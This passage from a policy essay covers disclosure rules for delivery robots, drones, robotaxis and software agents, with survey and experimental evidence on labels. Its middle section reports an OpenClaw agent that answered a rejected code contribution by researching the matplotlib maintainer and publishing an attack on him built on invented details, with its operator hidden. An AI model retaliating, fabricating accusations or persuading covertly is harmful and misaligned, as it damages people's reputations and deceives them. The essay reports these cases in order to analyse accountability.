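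She could have read a plate easily because the robot was standing still in front of her. Someone clipped from behind by a moving robot would find it harder. A person with good eyesight can read one-centimetre letters from about 3.5 metres. Pennsylvania lets these robots travel at up to 12 miles an hour in pedestrian areas, and at that speed a robot covers 3.5 metres in about two-thirds of a second. A large fleet number on each side, like the ones on buses, would be much more useful than a small plate with a full address.

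Drones are usually too far away for people to read a plate, so regulators require identification by radio instead. The US rule, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, dates from January 2021, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began enforcing it fully in March 2024. Most drones that need registration must broadcast an identification number, their position and speed, and the location of either the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone and app can receive this information. Since January 2024, the EU has required most newer drones to make a similar broadcast that includes the operator's registration number.

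The American broadcast doesn't include the operator's name. A woman with a drone hovering over her garden can find out where its operator is standing, but only the FAA and the police can look up who he is. Tyler Brennan, a drone user, argued in court that the rule amounted to an unconstitutional search, but a federal appeals court rejected his challenge in 2022. Hiding the name makes some sense for hobbyists, who might otherwise find an angry neighbour at the door, but much less for a company that delivers parcels by drone. Such a company has no home address to protect and could broadcast its name and telephone number, just as delivery robots display theirs.

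If the public can't look up the name, the scheme depends on officials who have access to it. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the police forces it contacted knew little about the signals or how to use them.

### Camera signs and street icons

Machines that move around in public also record people, and here the EU has the most detailed rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, lists what people must learn when somebody collects their data. This is far too much for a sign. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, therefore recommends two layers in its *Guidelines 3/2019* on video devices, which it finalised in January 2020:

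- The first layer is a warning sign that states who runs the camera, what it is for and what rights people have, along with anything about the recording that would surprise them.
- The second layer gives the remaining details, for example on a leaflet or a web page, and the sign explains where to find it.

People should be able to see the sign before they enter the area the camera covers. If the camera is fixed, the sign then helps them avoid it as well as identify it, because someone who objects can turn back at the door.

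The area a robotaxi records moves with it, so a pedestrian can't read a notice at the entrance and turn back. Suppose the car's cameras can make out a pedestrian from 200 metres. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car has been recording her for about 14 seconds by the time it reaches her, and she could read a notice on its side only in the last second or so. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem, at walking pace, in a 2025 case about Stockholm ticket inspectors who wore body cameras. It held that people must get the information when the camera records them, not later, and that a layered notice can be sufficient. A robotaxi company could print a camera symbol and a web address on its cars' doors. The pedestrian could then find out whom to ask for the recording, but the notice wouldn't help her avoid being recorded.

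Cities can also post notices on the street. Digital Trust for Places and Routines (DTPR) is a free set of hexagonal icons that began in 2019 at Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that was planning a high-tech district in Toronto. Another company, Helpful Places, now maintains it. One icon shows what a device is for, others show what kind of technology it uses and whether it can identify people, and another names the organisation responsible for it. A QR code links to details and a way to comment.

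No law requires DTPR, so it appears only where a city or company chooses to use it. But it does more than a camera sign to help residents contest a device politically, because it encourages them to question the device's purpose as well as its handling of their data. A resident who learns that a sensor on her street counts pedestrians to plan crossings may be content, or may ask why it has to be able to recognise them. However, the icons were designed for sensors and wouldn't show her how many people a fleet of robotaxis injures.

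### What people say they want

In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 British adults in late 2021, and 86% agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. In a US version of the survey a few months later, 78% agreed. They also surveyed 80 people with a professional interest in self-driving vehicles, and only 46% agreed.

The experts came from the researchers' own contacts and specialist forums, and almost 90% were men, so the exact figure means little. But a 40-point gap is hard to explain by an unusual sample alone. Three-quarters of the experts worked in some role on developing self-driving cars, and a label would constrain their product.

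These results reflect opinion in 2021, when few people in Britain had encountered a driverless car, so most respondents were imagining one. They could also agree without weighing any drawbacks, because nobody asked whether they would still want a label if it slowed traffic.

The more recent surveys come from organisations with a stake in the rules. In April 2025 a Japanese expert presented the UN lighting group with a survey of drivers in Japan, the US, the UK and Germany about the need for marker lamps on automated vehicles. UNECE's *ADS vehicle marker lamps* (2025) records that the chair then encouraged the task force to draft a separate regulation. It is odd to survey only drivers, since pedestrians have more to lose.

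The Korean project reported in September 2026 that 77.7% of respondents reacted positively to a combination of projected messages and displays. The share who trusted autonomous vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%, and the share who thought them safe rose from 21.6% to 37.3%. These increases don't clearly count in the displays' favour, because trust should depend on how well a car avoids pedestrians, and a message on the road can just as easily raise trust in a car that avoids them badly.

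### The crossing game

In the same survey, 77% of British respondents also wanted self-driving cars to be more cautious than human drivers. The best-known objection to labelling is that people will take advantage of a labelled car if they know it will always give way.

Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, set out the reasoning in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He treats a crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Each would like to go first, and a collision is bad for both but much worse for the pedestrian. With some illustrative numbers, the payoffs look like this:

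| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 1, car 0 | Pedestrian −9,999, car −999 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car 0 | Pedestrian 0, car 1 |

The pedestrian does best to cross if the car will give way and to wait if it won't, but in practice she can only estimate the chance, *q*, that it will keep going.

Her expected payoff from crossing: (1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9,999 = 1 − 10,000*q*.

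She should cross only if *q* is below one in 10,000. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop because he is drunk, distracted or stubborn. Crossing is then worth −9 to her, so she waits, and the drivers who would have stopped for her get to go first. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, crossing in front of it is worth 0.9, so she and the pedestrians behind her cross.

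The label matters because the pedestrian has to know which kind of car is coming. If a tenth of the cars drive themselves and she can't tell which, *q* is about 0.0009, crossing is worth −8, and she waits for all of them. With a label, she crosses in front of the self-driving ones. Someone who wants robotaxis to get through town at a reasonable speed therefore has a reason to make them look like ordinary cars.

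Disguising self-driving cars would work only for a while. In this example, once about 91% of cars drove themselves, pedestrians would do best to cross in front of any car, labelled or not. Disguise also works poorly for today's robotaxis, because their sensors make them easy to recognise. The objection therefore applies mainly to private cars that drive themselves some of the time, and the lamps would be most informative on those cars.

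The game also shows a danger to pedestrians that is separate from exploitation. A turquoise lamp looks the same on every make of car, so a pedestrian used to a safer fleet will cross when she sees the lamp on a new company's car. If that company's cars fail to stop once in 5,000 times, crossing in front of them is worth −1.

### What happened when researchers labelled cars

Several groups have tested whether people behave as the game predicts. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat, used signs to label the car as autonomous, and drove it around Stanford's campus. They recorded 67 pedestrians and cyclists who encountered it, most of whom behaved much as they would around any other car. The study had no unlabelled car for comparison.

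In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro et al., 2018), 24 participants stood at a roadside in the Netherlands as a car approached, sometimes with "self-driving" signs, and indicated when they would no longer cross. The signs made no statistically significant difference to the gap they needed to cross, although many participants thought afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them.

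Human drivers might also exploit cars labelled as self-driving. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Fuest and colleagues had 40 people drive a simulator through roadworks, a traffic jam and a lane change, each with and without a label on a nearby self-driving car. The label affected neither how people drove nor how they rated the other car. The researchers suggest that people may have recognized the car by its law-abiding driving even without the label.

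In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni et al., 2022), 18 drivers on a test route in the Netherlands behaved as the objection predicts. They pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car they took to be self-driving than in front of an ordinary one, and cut back in more closely after overtaking it. They came closer still if they had heard the self-driving car praised beforehand, so what people believe about the car seems to matter at least as much as the label.

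All of these studies are small. A study in which 24 people each see both versions has a good chance of finding an effect only if it is larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. With 40 people, the threshold is about 0.45. If the change in the gap that pedestrians accept has a standard deviation of one second, the Dutch roadside study had about a one-in-three chance of missing an average change of half a second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels seven metres in that time. Most participants were also meeting a labelled car for the first time, so they had little time to learn how to exploit it.

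By July 2026, drivers in China had had four years to learn what the blue lights mean. That month, the national standards committee said that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars with the lights or follow them too closely, according to Internet Info Agency's *National Auto Standards Committee Proposes Regulating "Blue Lights" to Enhance Road Safety* (2026). Sixth Tone reports that Zeng Qinglin, the general manager of a car brand, also complained that drivers cut in deliberately because they assume the system will brake, and that this startles the person at the wheel.

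The committee's statement includes no crash figures, and the committee also acted because of glare. Still, the statement and the evidence from the Dutch drivers suggest that exploitation by other motorists is a real problem. The evidence that pedestrians will do the same is much weaker.

### Who would lose if cars had no labels

Even if pedestrians stepped out more often, it isn't clear that they would be exploiting anyone. The law gives them priority at a zebra crossing, and a pedestrian who waits because one driver in 1,000 might hit her is giving up something she is entitled to. Millard-Ball thought that self-driving cars might make neighbourhoods better for walking for this reason. A company that hides that its cars are self-driving so that people will stay afraid of them is using the danger from bad human drivers to save its passengers a few seconds.

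Drivers who cut in front of a labelled self-driving car put others at risk. The car's passenger gets thrown forward, and the motorist or cyclist behind has to brake too. They have a serious complaint, but mainly against the driver who cut in. British learner drivers must display L-plates, even though some motorists bully them, because other people need to know when to leave more room. Police can deal with the bullies, and a self-driving car's cameras would give them unusually good evidence, though the cameras would also somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

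Fairness is another argument for labels, and it doesn't depend on how most people behave. In the British survey, 55% said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with self-driving vehicles. Some would want to hang back and let the car pass. Without a label, only people who know what the latest sensors look like can make that choice.

### People who can't see the lamp

Lamps and printed plates don't help a blind pedestrian, and neither does a QR code she can't find. The US and the EU require new electric cars to make a sound at low speeds, so she can hear that a car is there but not that software is driving it. She may have particular reason to want to know, because many blind people rely on drivers recognising a white cane, and she can't tell from the sound whether the software recognises one.

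Spoken notice isn't enough, because a deaf person won't hear a delivery robot that comes up behind him and says "excuse me". Deaf people need the same information as other bystanders, in a form they can use. The EU's disclosure rules for interactive AI may also apply to a robot that talks with people, but requiring it to identify itself in conversation doesn't help someone who can't hear it.

Spoken announcements can also make traffic harder to hear for blind people who listen for it to cross safely. In the example city, each resident meets robotaxis about 27 times a day, so one announcement per encounter would mean about 27 a day. Directional sounds that a car makes only when it is waiting for someone would interfere less.

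As the drone rules suggest, robots and self-driving cars could also broadcast a short signal. A phone could read it aloud to a blind person, show it as text or vibrate for a deaf person, and stay silent for everybody else. Unlike a lamp, the signal could give the company's name and a number to call, and a wheelchair user could ask for a warning when a robot is about to reach the same ramp. But people would need a charged phone and an app that worked with every company's machines. Nobody should have to carry a device to walk down a street safely, so the signal could only supplement a car's duty to stop for people.

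## What software agents must disclose to strangers

Unlike a vehicle, a software agent can't carry a lamp or a number plate, so any notice has to appear in the messages it sends or the pages it publishes. The notice could state that a machine is writing and who is responsible for it. In February 2026, a volunteer programmer knew he was dealing with an agent before it attacked him in public, but he still didn't know who was responsible for it when it stopped posting.

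### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up one operation, and Shambaugh turned it down. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and its volunteers had reserved this task for beginners to practice on. DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* reproduces Shambaugh's reply, in which he pointed out that Rathbun's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent.

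About half an hour later, the agent posted a link to an article it had published about Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes how the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked for personal information about him online, and presented invented details as fact. In the article, the agent accused him of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by AI. It later published an apology, but it left the article up and kept submitting code to other projects.

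About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its article. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw its report. He also wondered what would happen when he next applied for a job and the employer's AI found the agent's attack on him. He would then be in much the same position as the woman the recruiter's agent ranks.

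Nobody knew who ran the agent. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, and someone did so anonymously six days after the attack, calling the episode a social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent the agent little more than replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and not to have read the article before it appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's configuration file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account stopped posting.

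All of this is hard to check. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The activity records best fit the first explanation, since Shambaugh found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours into that stretch. But 404 Media notes that people have often passed off their own activity as that of agents, and the one person who could settle the matter remains anonymous.

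### What each fact was worth to him

Knowing he was dealing with a machine helped Shambaugh a good deal. A stranger who writes 1,100 angry words about someone overnight may be obsessed and possibly dangerous, but Shambaugh understood that probably no such person existed. He also knew roughly how these agents work, and spent several hours that day publishing his own account before the agent's version could spread.

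It didn't help him stop the agent. He could ask the agent to behave better, and it did apologise, but he needed the operator to make sure the article was taken down or to find out what instructions the agent had. He points out that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but nobody has to register an OpenClaw agent, and it can run on any home computer.

Suppose instead that he had known the operator's name but believed that a person had written the article. He would have had somebody to complain to, but also more reason to be afraid. Knowing that they are dealing with an agent helps people adapt to it, and knowing who operates it gives them recourse, so a rule that requires disclosing only one of these facts leaves out something people need.

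A label that mentions only AI can help the person responsible, because readers may conclude that nobody meant any harm. Shambaugh estimates a one-in-five chance that the operator was behind this attack. Someone with a grudge could have an agent carry out a future attack so that people blame the agent.

### The EU's rule for machines that talk to people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively, but national authorities will presumably follow the guidelines. Fines for violating Article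 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

A system has to meet four tests before the duty applies:

- It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office reply isn't.
- Its provider intends it to interact, which means that it and a person can exchange information or actions. Either of them can start, and a single message with a single reply is enough.
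- The interaction is direct. If a customer service worker uses AI to draft an email but properly reviews it and sends it herself, the customer gets no notice.
- A human being is on the other end, and not just another machine.

The notice must arrive by the first interaction, in a form people can perceive. A label at the top of an email is enough, but a sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Rathbun's disclosure would probably have failed this standard because it was on a separate website, even though Shambaugh happened to have looked at it.

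Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. If the public can reach the system, the provider also has to consider children, elderly people and others who might not realise what it is. Willison (2026), who writes about software, thought Rathbun's contribution was clearly AI-generated and noticed the suspicious crustacean emoji in its profile, but a beginner looking for a first task on matplotlib might have missed both.

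Paragraph 31 of the guidelines, which matters most to bystanders, covers agents that deal with people while carrying out a task, such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. These agents should disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, because people need to know who authorized the agent and who is responsible for the consequences. Since providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, they should build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, even through a chain of other agents.

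This would give Shambaugh both facts, but the second half, naming the agent's owner, has a weak legal basis. Article 50(1) mentions only that people are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission's own description of what a notice must contain likewise mentions only that the other party is artificial. A provider whose agents never name their owners could argue, and might well win, that the Commission had invented a duty legislators didn't vote for.

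Requiring an agent to name its owner every time would also go too far. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find out what ten clinics charge for an HIV test. She could phone all ten without giving her name, but on a strict reading of paragraph 31 her agent would have to tell each of them who she was. The clinics can quote a price without her name, though they do need a way to reach someone if the agent malfunctions and calls them 500 times.

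### The four bystanders under Article 50

The rule treats the four people introduced at the beginning very differently:

| Bystander | Does the agent interact with them? | Notice under Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in front of a robotaxi | Arguably, through its movements and hers | Probably none, because vehicle law covers the driving software |
| Wheelchair user facing a delivery robot | Probably | Yes, unless the AI is obvious |
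| Stranger who receives an agent's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Woman whom a recruiter's agent ranks | No | None |

A pedestrian can argue that she interacts with a self-driving car, because the European Commission counts physical actions as interaction, and when she steps forward and the car brakes, each has responded to the other. But Article 2(2) of the EU AI Act leaves the safety systems of road vehicles almost entirely to the EU's vehicle legislation, so Article 50 probably doesn't cover the software that drives the car. Whether she gets any notice then depends on other rules, such as those on marker lamps.

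Robots are on the Commission's list of systems that interact with people. A delivery robot's visible machinery makes it more obvious what it is, but a wheelchair user who encounters one may not know whether software or a remote operator is steering it. From the notice, she would learn only that it is AI.

The rule fits strangers best. It covers them even when the agent belongs to a private individual, because the provider must build the disclosure into the product regardless of who uses it.

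It is less clear what happens when there is no ordinary provider. Publishing an AI system under an open-source licence doesn't remove the duty to disclose, but someone who publishes only a component doesn't have that duty. A person who combines free components with a few companies' models and releases the result under a name of their own may therefore become the provider. Rathbun's operator could arguably have been one. The duty would then fall on someone who was already hiding, and the authorities would have to find that person before fining them.

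The notice goes to the recruiter, who talks to the agent, and not to the woman it ranks. The Commission specifically excludes search tools and decision-support systems that work in the background from this requirement. Colleagues whose comments an agent summarises for somebody else on the team also get no notice.

Article 50(1) is a rule against deception. The Commission explains that the notice should help people decide how far to trust what a system tells them. A shopkeeper must therefore be told that the agent asking about opening hours is AI. The article doesn't require notice to a woman who loses a job interview because of an agent's ranking, since the agent tells her nothing. The effect on her is more serious, but a rule against deception can't do much about it, and she needs one that covers decisions.

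### People whom an agent only assesses

Article 26(11) of the AI Act is such a rule. It applies to certain high-risk systems, which the Act lists by purpose, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If such a system makes decisions about people or helps to make them, the deployer has to inform those people that they are subject to it, even if they never interact with it. The recruiter would have to tell the woman that an agent had assessed her, which wouldn't be difficult, because the recruiter has her profile and presumably a way to contact her.

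The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems until 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 26(11) on its own won't entitle her to know her position in the ranking or the reasons for it. The recruiter might argue that a person who never applied isn't a candidate. That argument seems weak, because the Act's list covers recruitment as well as selection, and deciding whom to approach is a large part of recruitment.

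The article doesn't help people whom an agent affects in ways not on the list. Shambaugh's reputation suffered, but no recruiter, bank or public office was making a decision about him.

Until December 2027, data protection law fills part of the gap. Under the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month. It must also disclose any fully automated decision that significantly affects them. A recruiter who looks briefly at the ranking before calling candidates may claim that the decision wasn't fully automated. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and a ranking that determines who gets a call seems rather similar. The recruiter might still avoid informing candidates individually by showing that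 it would take disproportionate effort, which is more plausible for a search of 50,000 profiles than for one of fifty.

Colorado's disclosure rules may take effect before the EU's. The state's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state law in the US on high-risk AI, but Colorado replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The new law drops much of the risk management the old one required of companies. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes what remains as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

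This narrower law could still be quite useful to the ranked woman. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) expressly covers rankings and scores. The duties begin when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, so a recruiter can't avoid them by making the final choice in person. But people will argue about what "materially" means. If an agent sorts 500 profiles and the recruiter reads only the first twenty, the agent has clearly influenced what happened to the woman in position 480. If the recruiter reads all 500 and the order makes little difference, it may not have.

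### American laws about bots

US states have regulated bots for longer than the EU has, but more narrowly. California's 2018 law prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California in order to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them into buying or selling something or to influence their vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

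Both conditions exclude many cases. The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit deceived people about who was arguing with them, but the researchers weren't selling anything or trying to influence an election, so California's law would probably have allowed it even if every member of the forum had lived in the state. The law wouldn't have covered the attack on Shambaugh either, because Rathbun's website identified it as an agent and the code it offered him was free.

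Other states don't require an intent to deceive but still focus on commerce. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot to consumers if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. In Utah, a business using generative AI in an ordinary consumer transaction must disclose it only if the customer clearly asks. Utah's rule barely burdens honest businesses, but it is little use to customers who don't suspect they are dealing with AI and so have no reason to ask.

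These laws mainly protect customers, and bystanders benefit when they are in a similar position. None of the three requires a bot to name whoever runs it. That is less of a problem in a shop's chat window, where the customer already knows whose bot it is.

### What agency law adds

Agency law has for centuries covered people who act on behalf of others. The person who gives the instructions is the principal, the person who carries them out is the agent, and anyone the agent deals with is a third party. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have thought mostly about principals and agents and neglected third parties.

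What the third party knows affects who has to honour a contract. Suppose the stranger is selling a piano, and the agent that writes to him agrees to pay $3,000. He turns other buyers away, nobody comes to collect the piano, and he eventually sells it for $2,200. He has lost $800, and whom he can recover it from depends on what he knew:

| What the seller knew | If a human agent made the deal | If a software agent made it |
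|---|---|---|
| That there was a principal, and who it was | The principal | The principal |
| That there was a principal, but not who | The agent or the principal | The principal, if he can find them |
| Nothing about any principal | The agent or the principal | The principal, if he can find them |

A human agent who conceals the principal becomes a party to the contract. This gives the seller somebody to sue and the agent a strong reason to reveal whom they are working for. Software doesn't provide this protection, because a program has no money and can't be deterred by a lawsuit. A seller who doesn't know the principal has nobody to sue, so he needs the name more than he would if he were dealing with a person.

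Riedl and Desai expect ordinary online shopping to avoid much of the problem of not knowing whom an agent represents, because shops ask for payment details before they send anything. The problem remains when an agent can make promises before anybody pays, as with bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and doesn't know who was behind the booking. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to disclose whom they represent, as part of the honesty that developers already try to teach them.

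Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, acknowledge that agency law encourages but does not require disclosure that an agent is software. They still favour disclosure, partly because a business might reasonably want to turn such agents away. Amazon has tried to do this. National Law Review reports that it sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over how Perplexity's shopping agent identified itself on Amazon's site, and in March 2026 a court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The man selling his piano can't detect a disguised agent or pay lawyers to object, as a company of Amazon's size can.

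Nor would the contract rules have helped Shambaugh. He had turned the agent's offer down, so there was no contract for anyone to honour.

### Identifying whoever runs an agent

Because anyone can put a false name on a message, several proposals would let people verify who is behind an agent. The Commission's guidelines mention the EU's digital identity wallets, in which people can store electronic certificates, and a proposed version for businesses. Either could hold proof of an agent's identity and of what its owner has authorised it to do.

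Most such schemes would work in roughly this way:

1. The operator proves their identity to an issuer, such as a government office or a bank.
2. The issuer gives the agent a certificate linked to a secret digital key.
3. The agent uses the key to sign each message or post.
4. The recipient's software checks the signature and shows that a registered operator is responsible.
5. If something goes wrong, the recipient complains to the issuer, which forwards the complaint or, when the law allows, reveals the name.

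The last step would let the ten clinics see that somebody was accountable for the agent without learning the identity of the woman who wanted an HIV test. The US rule for drones also hides owners' names from the public. As with drones, companies need this privacy less, so a firm that sends agents to strangers could reasonably be required to give its name in the first message.

Shambaugh used a crude version of the same idea. He expected people to pretend to be Rathbun's operator, so he asked whoever came forward to send him a unique code and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the agent without revealing a name. But it depended on the operator's goodwill, whereas an issuer would already know whom to contact.

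Agents are harder to register than drones because software is easy to copy. AI Frontiers points out that an agent can split into several versions or merge with another, and that an identification scheme would have to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Agents also hand work to each other. If one company's travel agent asks another company's booking agent to write to a hotel, the booking agent's signature wouldn't show the hotel who started the process. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers still assume a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user, and that they should require records that make the whole chain traceable before the courts have to improvise.

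The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that workshop participants agreed people still have very limited ability to tell who is acting online, and for whom. In the US, Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would address some of this. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the bill would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a register of companies that provide agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US standards agency NIST would also have to find or develop open methods for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions.

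In a July 2026 analysis, the law professor Ellen Goodman presents the bill as a way to help agents work for their users against the power of large platforms. Protecting bystanders isn't its main purpose, but they could still benefit, because a method that proves to a platform whom an agent works for could also prove it to a stranger. However, a register of the companies that sell agents wouldn't, by itself, identify a person who sets up an agent at home.

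Disclosure is harder to get from people who don't want to be identified. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has suggested a licence plate for AI agents, and Desai and Riedl reply that bad actors will ignore it, as spammers ignore the rules on email. A scheme that most people follow could also make the unlabelled agents more convincing. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages from unknown senders come from agents, and 450 of those are labelled. Only 50 of the 550 unlabelled messages would then come from agents, so recipients would have more reason to assume that an unlabelled message came from a person.

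Unsigned messages from agents: 500 × 0.1 = 50.

Unsigned messages from people: 500.

Share of unsigned messages that come from agents: 50/550 ≈ 9%.

If most agents disclosed that they were software, people who used to suspect many of their messages would have good reason to trust one without a disclosure. The few agents that still did not disclose would belong to the operators most worth worrying about.

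Platforms can do some of the enforcing, so this objection isn't decisive. Shambaugh wants them to be required to do it, alongside rules on identification and operator liability. GitHub, the site where Rathbun submitted its code, could require an account that posts around the clock to show a certificate or prove that a person runs it. Some operators would get around this, but Rathbun's seems to have done little to hide beyond not giving a name. If GitHub had held a verified contact for the account, it could have passed on Shambaugh's complaint that same evening. He might never have learned who the operator was, but he wouldn't have had to wait six days for the operator to decide to write to him.

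## Whether notice is meaningful

Scott Shambaugh was unusually well placed to act on the knowledge that he was dealing with an agent. Most people who encounter an agent know less and have less time, so telling them may not help.

### The argument that notice protects the company

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the best-known attack on notice, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) examine laws that require one party to give another a standard set of facts to help them decide. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects ranging from mortgages to dog breeding. They argue that these laws usually fail because they depend on legislators choosing the right facts, companies explaining them clearly, and the public reading, understanding and using them, each of which is unlikely.

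Applied to bystanders, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Notice helps a person only if she receives it, understands it, has time to act on it and has an acceptable alternative.
2. Bystanders usually lack at least one of these.
3. So notice usually doesn't help bystanders.
4. The party that gives notice benefits anyway, because it can say that it warned people.
5. So notice mostly protects the party that gives it.

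Contract law provides an example of step 4. American courts can strike out an oppressive term if the company hid it from the customer. But a company that properly handed over the right form hasn't hidden the term, even if nobody read the form. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators who pass a disclosure law tend to feel they have dealt with the problem, and then don't write the stricter rule that might have solved it.

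*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argues that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the book overreaches and ignores many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The book's criticism is also narrower than the quotation suggests, because it concerns information meant to help someone choose, as when a borrower compares two loans. That includes notice that helps a bystander avoid a robotaxi, but not notice that helps them find out whom to complain to or persuade a council to lower a speed limit.

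### Who receives a notice and understands it

People skip notices even when they have to click past them. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American who read the privacy policy of every website she used would need about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 93% accepted terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child.

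Notices that people have to ask for do even worse. In the EU, shoppers have a right to ask whether a product contains certain hazardous chemicals. *Do consumers care about substances of very high concern in articles?* surveyed 1,299 people who said they were interested in harmful substances in products. Of these, 637 had heard of the regulation, 469 had also heard of the right to ask, and 114 intended to use it. Only 42, about 3% of those surveyed, were using it. A right to ask recruiters about their agents would probably do no better for the woman an agent ranked, because she would have to guess which recruiters to ask.

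Some bystanders have no right to a notice. Sella-Villa points out that most privacy laws protect only data about identifiable people. A robotaxi's recordings may show a pedestrian only as a member of a group, such as wheelchair users, and the company can still use those recordings to make decisions that affect the whole group.

Notices that do arrive can confuse people. American water suppliers must send their customers a yearly report on what is in the water. According to the law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, the Environmental Protection Agency found in 2011 that the public considered these reports confusing, misleading and alarming. Even a very simple label can lead people to the wrong conclusion. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an "AI-generated" label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible.

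Better design can solve part of this problem. In one of the experiments described below, 98% of the people who saw a prominent AI label remembered it afterwards. But however a label is designed, a pedestrian has at most a second or two to read it on the side of a car, and the experiments with labelled vehicles found little change in pedestrians' behaviour. Better design also can't provide another ramp for a wheelchair user, or another job market for the woman ranked by the recruiter's agent.

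Step 2 is therefore right about three of the four bystanders, but not about the stranger who receives an agent's messages. If the first message is labeled as written by an AI, he can understand the notice, think it over for a day and delete the message without losing anything.

### What people do with an AI label

Even when all four conditions hold, the label may change very little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The increase differed by 0.1 points between participants who saw the AI label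 and those who saw no label, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested something closer to an agent that contacts strangers. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that was supposedly working for a political campaign. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The bot was the same for everyone, and only the notice varied:

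| What participants saw | Average shift towards the bot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the bot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

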